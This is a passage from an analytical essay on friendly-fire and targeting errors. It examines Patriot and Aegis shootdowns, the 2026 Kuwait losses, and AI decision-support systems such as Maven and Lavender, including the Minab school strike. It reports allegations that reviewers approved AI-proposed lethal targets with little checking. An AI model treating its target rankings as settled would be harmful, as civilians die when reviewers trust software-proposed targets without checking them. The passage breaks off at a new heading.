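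Hawley had campaigned for better training for years, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees weapons testing independently of the Army, reached a similar view. After the test of PDB-7, which ran from May 2012 to January 2013, DOT&E found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. The Army had also transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy, which left the test with many novices and wide differences in skill.

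DOT&E recommended launching test targets without warning, at any point within a long window. General Vane had described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew that knows roughly when the target is coming doesn't have to stay alert through a long wait, so the test gives little evidence of whether the crew would be paying attention on an ordinary night.

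### Mode 5 and false tracks

The next release, PDB-8, was supposed to reduce false tracks, improve identification and upgrade Patriot's use of Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that replaces Mode 4. DOT&E reported that in trials in 2015 and 2016, faults in the new software made Patriot send too many IFF queries and made its IFF perform worse than in PDB-7. The Army wrote a correction, which was to be checked in the next round of tests. Patriot also did not always detect or classify targets properly, though most of these targets were simulated.

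A better IFF mode would not have protected the Tornado if its transponder had lost power. A crew that trusts the new mode more may also be too quick to take a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft is hostile.

Progress on the anti-radiation label was slower. DOT&E had asked the Army to fly a real anti-radiation missile target against Patriot to check the models and simulations that testers relied on. The Army postponed the flight until 2021 because it had no suitable target. In 2016, 13 years after a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, testers were still waiting to see how the system handled a real one.

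The operational test of PDB-8 ended in November 2017. DOT&E judged that PDB-8 was at least as effective as PDB-7, but that the old shortfalls in training and reliability continued. It also found new problems in "human-systems integration", the fit between equipment and the people who use it, and its only recommendation was to fix them. These problems could involve how the console displays a doubtful track, or something unrelated to friendly fire. The details are in a classified report from April 2018, and those for PDB-7 are in another from April 2013. DOT&E has not published how often Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft in any of these tests, or how often a crew caught the mistake.

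### Connecting the radars

The Army's longer-term answer to Patriot batteries operating in isolation is the Integrated Battle Command System. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, it connects Patriot radars and launchers, the smaller Sentinel air-surveillance radars and a set of operations centres over one network, so a crew can use tracks from radars other than its own. In a 2015 flight test, Patriot hit a low-flying cruise missile using data from a distant Sentinel.

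This could provide the independent check that crews lacked in 2003, because a Sentinel is a different radar and may not make the same mistake as a Patriot radar. The benefit depends on whether crews can see which radar reported what. If the network merges all the reports into a single track, one radar's error could appear on every screen as if all the radars had confirmed it. A battery that loses its connection to the network must again rely mainly on its own radar.

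DOT&E sent decision-makers a classified assessment of IBCS in March 2023, before the Army decided on full-rate production. More than a year later, it was still asking the Army to correct the deficiencies it had found and demonstrate the corrections. In October 2025, soldiers using IBCS intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a follow-up test (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). The test was useful, but it showed that soldiers could hit targets, not that they could avoid firing on friendly aircraft. DOT&E had recommended testing Patriot in large exercises with many types of allied aircraft, which would come much closer to the conditions of 2003. That recommendation was still open in 2016.

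A new radar that covers all directions is further behind. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* rates it "not currently suitable", largely because the prototypes broke down too often and took too long to set up and move. Testers also lacked the data to judge how well it works against ballistic missiles.

### Ukraine and the Gulf

Patriot has seen far more combat since 2022 than it did in Iraq. Ukrainian crews have fired it at Russian missiles, and American and Gulf crews have fired it at Iranian ones. Several friendly-fire cases have raised the question of whether Patriot has again shot down an allied aircraft.

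On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack by aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and other outlets repeated this, including DefenseMirror in *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"*. Because Kuwait owns Patriots, the incident looked like a possible repeat of 2003. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* added that its pilot may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. CENTCOM had not confirmed this account,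 but it is more specific than the first and makes it unlikely that a Patriot shot down the jets.

A fourth American fighter, an F-16, was lost on 4 December, but clearly not to Patriot. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

The most serious suspicion is that a Patriot hit a Ukrainian F-16 that crashed during a Russian bombardment in August 2024, killing its pilot. It was the first reported loss of a Western-supplied F-16 in Ukraine, according to Novikov (2024) in *Ukraine F-16 jet crashes during Russian attack, killing pilot*. Four days after the crash, DefenseMirror reported that Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had hit the jet. Novikov and Arhirova (2024), in *Ukrainian president fires air force commander after fatal F-16 crash*, reported that American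 experts had joined the inquiry and that Ukraine's president had dismissed the air force commander. The dismissal does not establish why the jet crashed, and Ukraine does not appear to have published a finding.

Patriot probably harmed people on its own side in Bahrain on 9 March 2026, though not by mistaking an aircraft for a missile. An explosion in a neighbourhood there damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) used a video of the launch to trace an interceptor from an American-operated battery to the neighbourhood. They concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that it had passed overhead, and thought it had caused most of the damage by exploding at low altitude. They considered an Iranian drone a less likely cause, partly because nobody had found drone debris. The video does not show what the crew was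 shooting at or whether the target was real.

None of these cases includes a confirmed Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft, which is encouraging but hard to turn into a rate. In 2003, Patriot made two mistaken shootdowns for every nine real missiles it engaged. At that ratio, the 125 missiles of the twelve-day war would have been accompanied by about 28 mistaken shootdowns. But this comparison overstates Patriot's improvement, because the number of mistakes depends on how many friendly aircraft fly past the batteries, not on how many missiles the enemy fires.

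Counting by sorties is fairer. The 2003 rate was one shootdown for every 20,500 coalition sorties. If shootdowns occurred at random at that rate, another war with 41,000 sorties would have about a 14 per cent chance of passing without one. That chance would fall to 5 per cent at roughly 61,000 sorties. American aircraft may well have flown that many in the war with Iran, which has lasted more than nine months according to Abraham's *Iran war*, but the relevant number is how many sorties came within reach of a Patriot battery that was ready to fire.

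## Mistaken shootdowns involving other air-defence systems

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner crossing the Strait of Hormuz, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending as it approached. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The crew therefore seem to have acted against accurate information, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, whose computers gave them false information.

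### How a climbing airliner came to be "descending"

Aegis connects a ship's radar to computers that track objects, help classify them and match weapons to targets. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters and in a gun battle with Iranian boats. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding writes that four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. That is far more time than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado, although the Vincennes crew were also fighting the boats.

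The Navy and Congress pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit it. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. If expectation was the cause, the crew trusted their own beliefs over the machine's data, which is the reverse of automation bias.

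Later researchers thought that information overload and awkward displays were more likely causes than a shared delusion. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, a controller had to subtract readings taken at different times, in his head, on a scratch pad or on a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on warships off Vietnam. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator showing the rate of change in altitude, and he told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it.

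The crew may also have misread the distance to the aircraft as its altitude. Distance shrinks as an aircraft approaches, so anyone who confused the two columns would have thought the airliner was steadily descending when it was climbing.

A third explanation involves the numbers that operators use to call up tracks. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, reconstructed the sequence. The Vincennes had been tracking the airliner as number 4474, while a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, had it as 4131. Aegis apparently identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept the Sides's number. Moments later, someone on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474. By then the computer had given that number to a US Navy aircraft that really was descending, to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

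If Dotterway is right, the crew trusted the computer after all, and it gave them correct information about the wrong aircraft. I still hesitate to call that automation bias, because the display didn't show that the number had changed. In reply to people who have called the mix-up a freak occurrence, Ding says the designers should have foreseen the risk and at least built in an alert, which seems fair.

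The display criticism and the track-number explanation require different remedies. Jaffe's indicator would have helped a controller who was misreading figures for the right aircraft. If he had called up the Navy jet instead, the indicator would not have helped and might have made him more certain, since it would have confirmed that "4474" was descending.

Kahn and her co-authors treat the case as an example of bias towards human judgement over the machine. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which would mean the crew rejected the computer more blatantly. Ding, citing the Navy's official investigation, says only that the system provided accurate data, including the altitude. His narrower claim is safer, and it means that a badly frightened crew had a correct altitude reading to weigh against their fear. The tactical officer may not have seen that reading. According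 to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites, he was uncomfortable with computers, and a fellow officer said he used his screen to hold sticky notes.

### How Aegis divides up the automation

An Aegis commander controls automation through "doctrines", standing rules that the crew can switch on separately. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare these doctrines with Patriot's modes.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
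|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | A sailor assigns friend, unknown or hostile | An operator does the same |
| Identify automatically | Separate doctrines send IFF queries in a chosen area, assign identities, and remove tracks judged to be clutter | A single automatic identification mode |
| Recommend a shot | "Auto SM" flags threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic mode |
| Fire unless stopped | "Auto-Special" engages threats that meet set parameters | Automatic mode |

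Auto-Special applies only to tracks that meet its parameters, so a captain can in principle let the system fire by itself at a fast, low missile heading for the ship while people decide whether to fire on any aircraft. This is finer control than Hawley described in Patriot, but it shares a weakness with Patriot's ballistic missile setting, because the software can still misclassify an aircraft as a missile. The doctrine that removes clutter carries the opposite risk, because operators cannot question a track that is no longer on the screen.

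The crew can also block launches with a Fire Inhibit Switch. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the Naval War College, opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis to require permission before it fires, which Montgomery describes as normal peacetime practice. When a salvo of supersonic missiles arrives, the crew have less than five seconds to respond, and they lose the ship. Montgomery, a Navy commander, worries that sailors who learn in peacetime to put human judgement first will trust the machine too little when war starts. A fictional scenario can't show how likely that is, but it illustrates why a navy would want an automatic setting.

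### Two services, two kinds of bias

In a comparison for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Army and Navy own very similar weapons but have taught their people opposite attitudes to them. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and drilled crews in routines. They add that an operator confirmed some of the 2003 engagements in semi-automatic mode, but don't specify which ones. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is set to run automatically.

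A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted as evidence of this scepticism, warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises directing as many air units as possible to a contact that doesn't reply. But it adds that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". So the Navy taught its sailors to doubt the equipment, but to treat the lack of a reply as proof of an enemy when they had little time. The crew that shot down the Tornado made much the same inference.

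The paper concludes that an organisation can build in a bias either way and that neither is safe. That is plausible, but one notorious failure in each of two services is weak evidence for it. The failures were 15 years apart, one of them involved a ship with a new system, and the paper does not count how many friendly or civilian aircraft each service's crews correctly left alone. Manuals also describe how a service wants its people to behave, which may not be how they behave under missile attack. The paper came out in November 2024, and a Navy crew provided a good test of its conclusion the following month.

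### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft, and its two crew ejected just in time. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times (2025) reported that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

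The strike group was under attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement, and had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A year later the Navy published a heavily redacted 152-page investigation. It held the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, responsible for the decision to shoot, so the ship did not fire automatically.

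Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16 is a data network through which an aircraft automatically reports its identity and position. Both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 went down completely for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shots. The ship's IFF failed intermittently and in several ways. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the investigators wrote that the team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles" (quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

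The label "unknown" accurately described what could be determined from the equipment, but either a sailor or a doctrine in the Aegis software then changed it to "missile". The published accounts don't establish which. If it was a sailor, the crew over-trusted the absence of a friendly signal. If it was the software, they also accepted a false label, which would make the case much more like the Patriot shootdowns.

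The evidence for over-trust is unusually direct. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

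Automation bias also requires that better evidence was available to the operators. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. At about the moment of the first shot, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled a cruise missile. The redactions make it hard to tell which of these clues had reached the Gettysburg's own consoles, but the finding is stronger than anything the British or American governments published about the Tornado's crew or the battery that killed them.

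The shootdown had many other causes. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had not helped plan that day's raid on Yemen. Hodges was surprised when commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. One of the aircrews radioed "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to hold fire. A quicker order could have done little for the first jet, though, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute.

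Expectation is the hardest of these causes to separate from over-trust. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If someone had told the new watch that IFF was faulty, a careful officer would have given little weight to an "unknown" symbol and looked for other evidence. But an officer who was certain that no friendly aircraft were still in the air might have fired anyway, because IFF hardly matters if there are no friendly aircraft to hit. However, that belief may have come partly from a screen that showed no friendly symbols. The public record doesn't show where the belief came from, so it isn't enough to determine whether over-trust was the main cause or one of several.

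I think over-trust explains more here than in the Vincennes case, where nobody has shown that the crew relied on a faulty system they had reason to doubt. But it was a different kind of over-trust from the kind the Army taught. The Navy left the decision to fire to people, as Kahn and her colleagues had described, and those people relied on sensors and networks that weren't working. More human control over the launch would not have given them better information about what was in the air.

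The investigators called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also blamed himself for failing to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude". A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only those in the strike group, and the service has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

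### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and the public evidence barely establishes who fired. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who reportedly launched three missiles is suspected of shooting them down. The day after the shootdown, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

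The type of missile has been inferred from indirect evidence. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind with a heat-seeking missile carrying a fairly small warhead. Footage that appears to show one of the jets spinning down without its tail fins is consistent with that account. A heat-seeking missile homes in on engine heat and cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so the pilot must identify the target correctly before launch.

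An automated system may have contributed to the Kuwaiti pilot's mistake. The same former pilot says the normal procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft by eye. Automated identification played some part if the F-15Es had their IFF switched off, which is unclear, or if a ground controller passed on a false track, but not if the pilot simply mistook an F-15E for an enemy by sight. That would be a strange mistake in daylight, but Kuwaiti forces had just been fighting off what their government called "hostile aerial targets", and a day earlier an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country. The pilot's three launches also look more like the result of one mistaken belief than three separate failures of identification.

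New Lines magazine headlined its article about the incident with the danger of AI systems, although the article also mentioned the report of a Kuwaiti fighter. No public evidence so far connects AI to the shootdown. Central Command does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, and until it does, over-trust in automation is no better supported as an explanation than fear, a missed radio call or a pilot's bad guess.

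Even less is known about the American F-16 that another US aircraft brought down on 4 December 2026. A full investigation is under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Central Command's preliminary description, "incorrect targeting", does not indicate the cause. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon now intends to use the phrase in place of "friendly fire" whenever American or allied units fire on their own side, whether the mistake began with a pilot, a controller or a computer.

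## Human review of targets proposed by AI software

An *AI decision-support system* proposes, ranks or describes targets, and a human decides whether to attack. The people who check these targets usually work far from danger, unlike a Patriot crew, which has to decide quickly because a missile may be about to hit it. A building on the target list will also still be there the next day. But reviewers still run short of time because the software can propose targets much faster than they can check them.

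The two jobs also differ in how mistakes are discovered. When a Patriot shoots down a friendly jet, an air force soon notices the missing aircraft. Someone who approves a strike on the wrong house may never learn of the mistake, because the attacker often has nobody on the ground and may record the dead as enemy fighters. Reviewers who never hear about their errors have no reason to start checking more carefully.

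### From sensor data to a proposed target

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

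Models like these normally produce a score, and somebody must decide how high it has to be before a yellow box appears, though the box itself looks definite. A lower threshold finds more real targets but also marks more tractors as tanks. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old, and computer vision has improved since.

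They also measure only the easier part of the problem. A reviewer can check a box around a tank by looking at the picture. If the record describes a building as a headquarters, the picture may not help much, because the reviewer needs to know who uses the building now. That means finding out where the description came from, how old it is and whether anything contradicts it. This could take hours, and the screen may not show that it is necessary.

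Maven also includes large language models, which until 2026 meant Anthropic's Claude. CSIS reports that these models can answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but gave no error rates. A written summary is harder to check than a yellow box because a reviewer has to read the underlying documents to see what the model left out.

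It is unclear how far a language model chose targets in the war with Iran. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS makes a different claim, that Maven as a whole helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Much of Maven is not a language model, and planners may already have had many of those targets on their lists. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. These statements are compatible if the software ranks the list and a human approves each entry, but the value of that approval depends on how carefully the human checks each target.

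In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The dispute over weapons concerned systems with no human reviewer, and it did not settle how much checking a reviewer must do when there is one.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations about rushed review concern Israel's war in Gaza. They involve the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants.

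The Israeli military announced on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel helped it produce targets at a fast pace, and that an analyst reviewed each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said in an interview that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the new system produced 100 a day, half of which were attacked. The air force may have left the other half alone because it had no aircraft free or no reason to hurry, so Kochavi's figures do not show that reviewers rejected those targets as mistakes. An intelligence officer told the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that there was no time to examine targets in depth, and that the unit was judged by how many it produced.

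Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, using surveillance data and resemblance to known militants. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people.

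According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. It found that about 90 per cent were correct and then let officers adopt the lists without examining why Lavender had selected each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human". This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but would miss other errors the officers said Lavender made, such as marking a policeman, a militant's brother or a man using a second-hand phone.

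If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real connection to a militant group, or only a loose one. But the rate depended on the army's own intelligence about who was a member. The officers said commanders kept changing the score at which a person counted as a militant, and a rate measured at one threshold would not hold at a lower one. The rate also excluded relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed a correctly identified man at home.

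The Israeli military denied much of this. It told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a video of a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas by their resemblance to known ones. The officer also stressed that people made the decisions. His lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's statement about prediction, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target during the war.

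The Guardian's Lavender article drew on the same six interviews, so it adds little independent support. Accounts from six people with direct experience are good evidence that some officers worked this way, but they can't establish how common it was. The military has not released records that would show how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected. The claim that officers had 20 seconds per target is therefore credible for some of them at one stage of the war, but unproven as an average.

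If the officers are right, "over-trust" poorly describes what their commanders did, because the commanders had an estimate of the error rate and accepted it. A Patriot crew might similarly fire on a target with a doubtful label because it fears an incoming missile more than a mistaken shot. The reviewers did rely on the machine instead of looking for evidence themselves, but the army had told them they could do so.

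### How many minutes each target gets

If software proposes N targets a day and a proper check takes m minutes, checking them all takes N × m minutes a day. A unit with R reviewers, each working w minutes a day, has R × w minutes available, so each proposal can get at most R × w / N minutes on average.

CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps using Maven, with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people did nothing but review targets for ten hours a day, they would have 12,000 minutes between them. If they received 1,000 proposals that day, about the number of targets struck on the first day in Iran, each proposal would get 12 minutes of one person's time.

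| Proposals a day | Reviewers | Minutes for each proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

If two people must check each target separately, the time available for each check halves. Twelve minutes may be enough to confirm that a box contains a rocket launcher, but it is very little time to trace an old description of a building back to its source. The example assumes a cell the size of one used in an exercise. The number of people who worked on targets in Iran is not public, but the United States surely had many more.

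Reviewers can also do some of the work before the day of the strike. The same 20 people could spend an hour on each of 1,000 fixed sites in five working days before a war begins. When a building has been in a database for years, reviewers are short of time partly because the check was left until late. They have much less choice about when to check targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving launcher.

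In Gaza, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. A team of 100 spending half an hour on each would need about 18 or 19 such days. That is a large effort but probably not impossible for a military with a big intelligence service, so the number of names does not by itself explain a 20-second review.

### The school in Minab

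On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier reports put the toll at 165 to 175 or more. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command testified that the deaths "correlated" with an American attack.

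The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, states that US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images showed a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not exchange data.

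UN-appointed experts concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building they hit, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, but the finding agrees with American press accounts of an outdated record. If the experts and the press are both right, the mistake happened before launch, when somebody could have compared the record with a recent picture.

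Accounts conflict over AI's part in the strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said that humans were at fault. Semafor explained that reviewers working from the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with earlier ones. In September and October, Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributed the strike to a combination of failures, including outdated intelligence and heavy reliance on AI. Crust News described this as "overreliance" when summarising Bloomberg's October report.

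Both accounts could be correct. People had failed to correct the record long before Maven displayed it, so AI did not create the original error. But if Maven ranked the school high on a list and reviewers took its rank to mean that someone had checked it, the software helped the error get through. That would be automation bias, because better evidence existed in the images and possibly in the analyst's note. If reviewers knew they should compare the images but had no time, the schedule was a bigger problem than their trust in the machine. If they relied only on the database entry, they over-trusted a record that a person had written, which can happen without AI.

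The investigation's findings may show which of these happened. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since. The claim about overreliance therefore still rests on officials' descriptions of a document that outsiders can't read.

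It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone examined the intelligence failure. In July, CNN reported on a separate intelligence review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes that review as delayed, while Crust News says it was never ordered. An official told CNN that "there was no detailed analysis conducted". This matters for more than assigning blame, because an error in one old record suggests there may be others.

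According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever tools they use, including software that proposes targets. What is feasible depends on the time and information available. A military that buys software to speed up its targeting partly chooses how much time its reviewers have.

### Can the software catch mistakes too?

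Defenders of these systems can cite Minab as an argument for more software. Evidence that the site was a school existed before the strike, but nobody checked the target record against it. A program that compared every target with recent images, public maps and analysts' notes might have flagged the school in seconds. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, a reviewer can spend far longer thinking about each target even if the whole process is quicker.

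Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still can't correct the official database itself, so a bad record remains until a person acts on the flag.

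These checks will help only if they use evidence independent of the original record. A language model given five reports copied from one old database entry may produce a confident summary that cites all five as if they were independent. Reviewers may also learn to dismiss the software's flags if most of them turn out to be false.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. Its explainer gives convincing evidence that the system is fast, but no measurements of rigour. A military can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. CSIS estimates that the first day's strikes were ten times what was possible before Maven, which suggests that much of the time saved was used to strike more targets.

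AI can therefore reduce the error rate and still increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a military strikes 100 targets a day and gets 4 per cent wrong, making four mistakes. With better software, it strikes 1,000 a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, making 20. If the list of targets is fixed, the faster campaign ends sooner and makes half as many mistakes in total. If the list grows because the software keeps finding more targets, the total rises. Lawfare warns of this second outcome, in which bad data produces bad results much faster and on a much larger scale.

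*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in the Iran war. The war is large enough to provide evidence about mistaken strikes, but a count of strikes doesn't show how many hit the wrong target. The Minab strike became known because it killed more than a hundred children in a recognisable building. Outsiders usually learn much less, as in February 2024, when the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify those targets. Airwars reports that, according to Iraq's government, the strikes hit civilian sites. Without records linking each proposal to its result, nobody outside the military can tell whether the software had marked those sites or whether a reviewer had questioned them.

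To settle the argument, investigators would need to find out what each strike in a random sample hit, including strikes nobody has complained about. They would also need records of which targets reviewers rejected, how long reviewers spent on each target, and which documents and images they opened. A high rejection rate alone would not show good review, because the software might be making many obvious mistakes. Comparing the results with strikes planned without AI would show whether the software helped, if the two groups contained similar targets.

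Officials could test reviewers more directly by hiding 50 known civilian sites among the proposed targets in a large exercise, giving some reviewers two minutes per target and others half an hour, and counting how many of the 50 each group caught. If the group with more time caught 45 and the other caught 10, the number of targets would be the main problem. If both caught only 10, longer reviews would help little, and the military would need to give reviewers better evidence.

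## Methods for matching operators' trust to a system's reliability

A remedy for over-trust has to make operators rely on the machine less when it is wrong without making them rely on it much less when it is right. An operator who rejected everything the machine proposed would never act on a false alarm, but would also fail to stop any missiles. Researchers have found ways to meet this requirement with volunteers in simulations, but there is much less evidence from real crews. Some of the most promising remedies for Patriot would change the software or the orders rather than the operator.

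### What well-calibrated trust looks like

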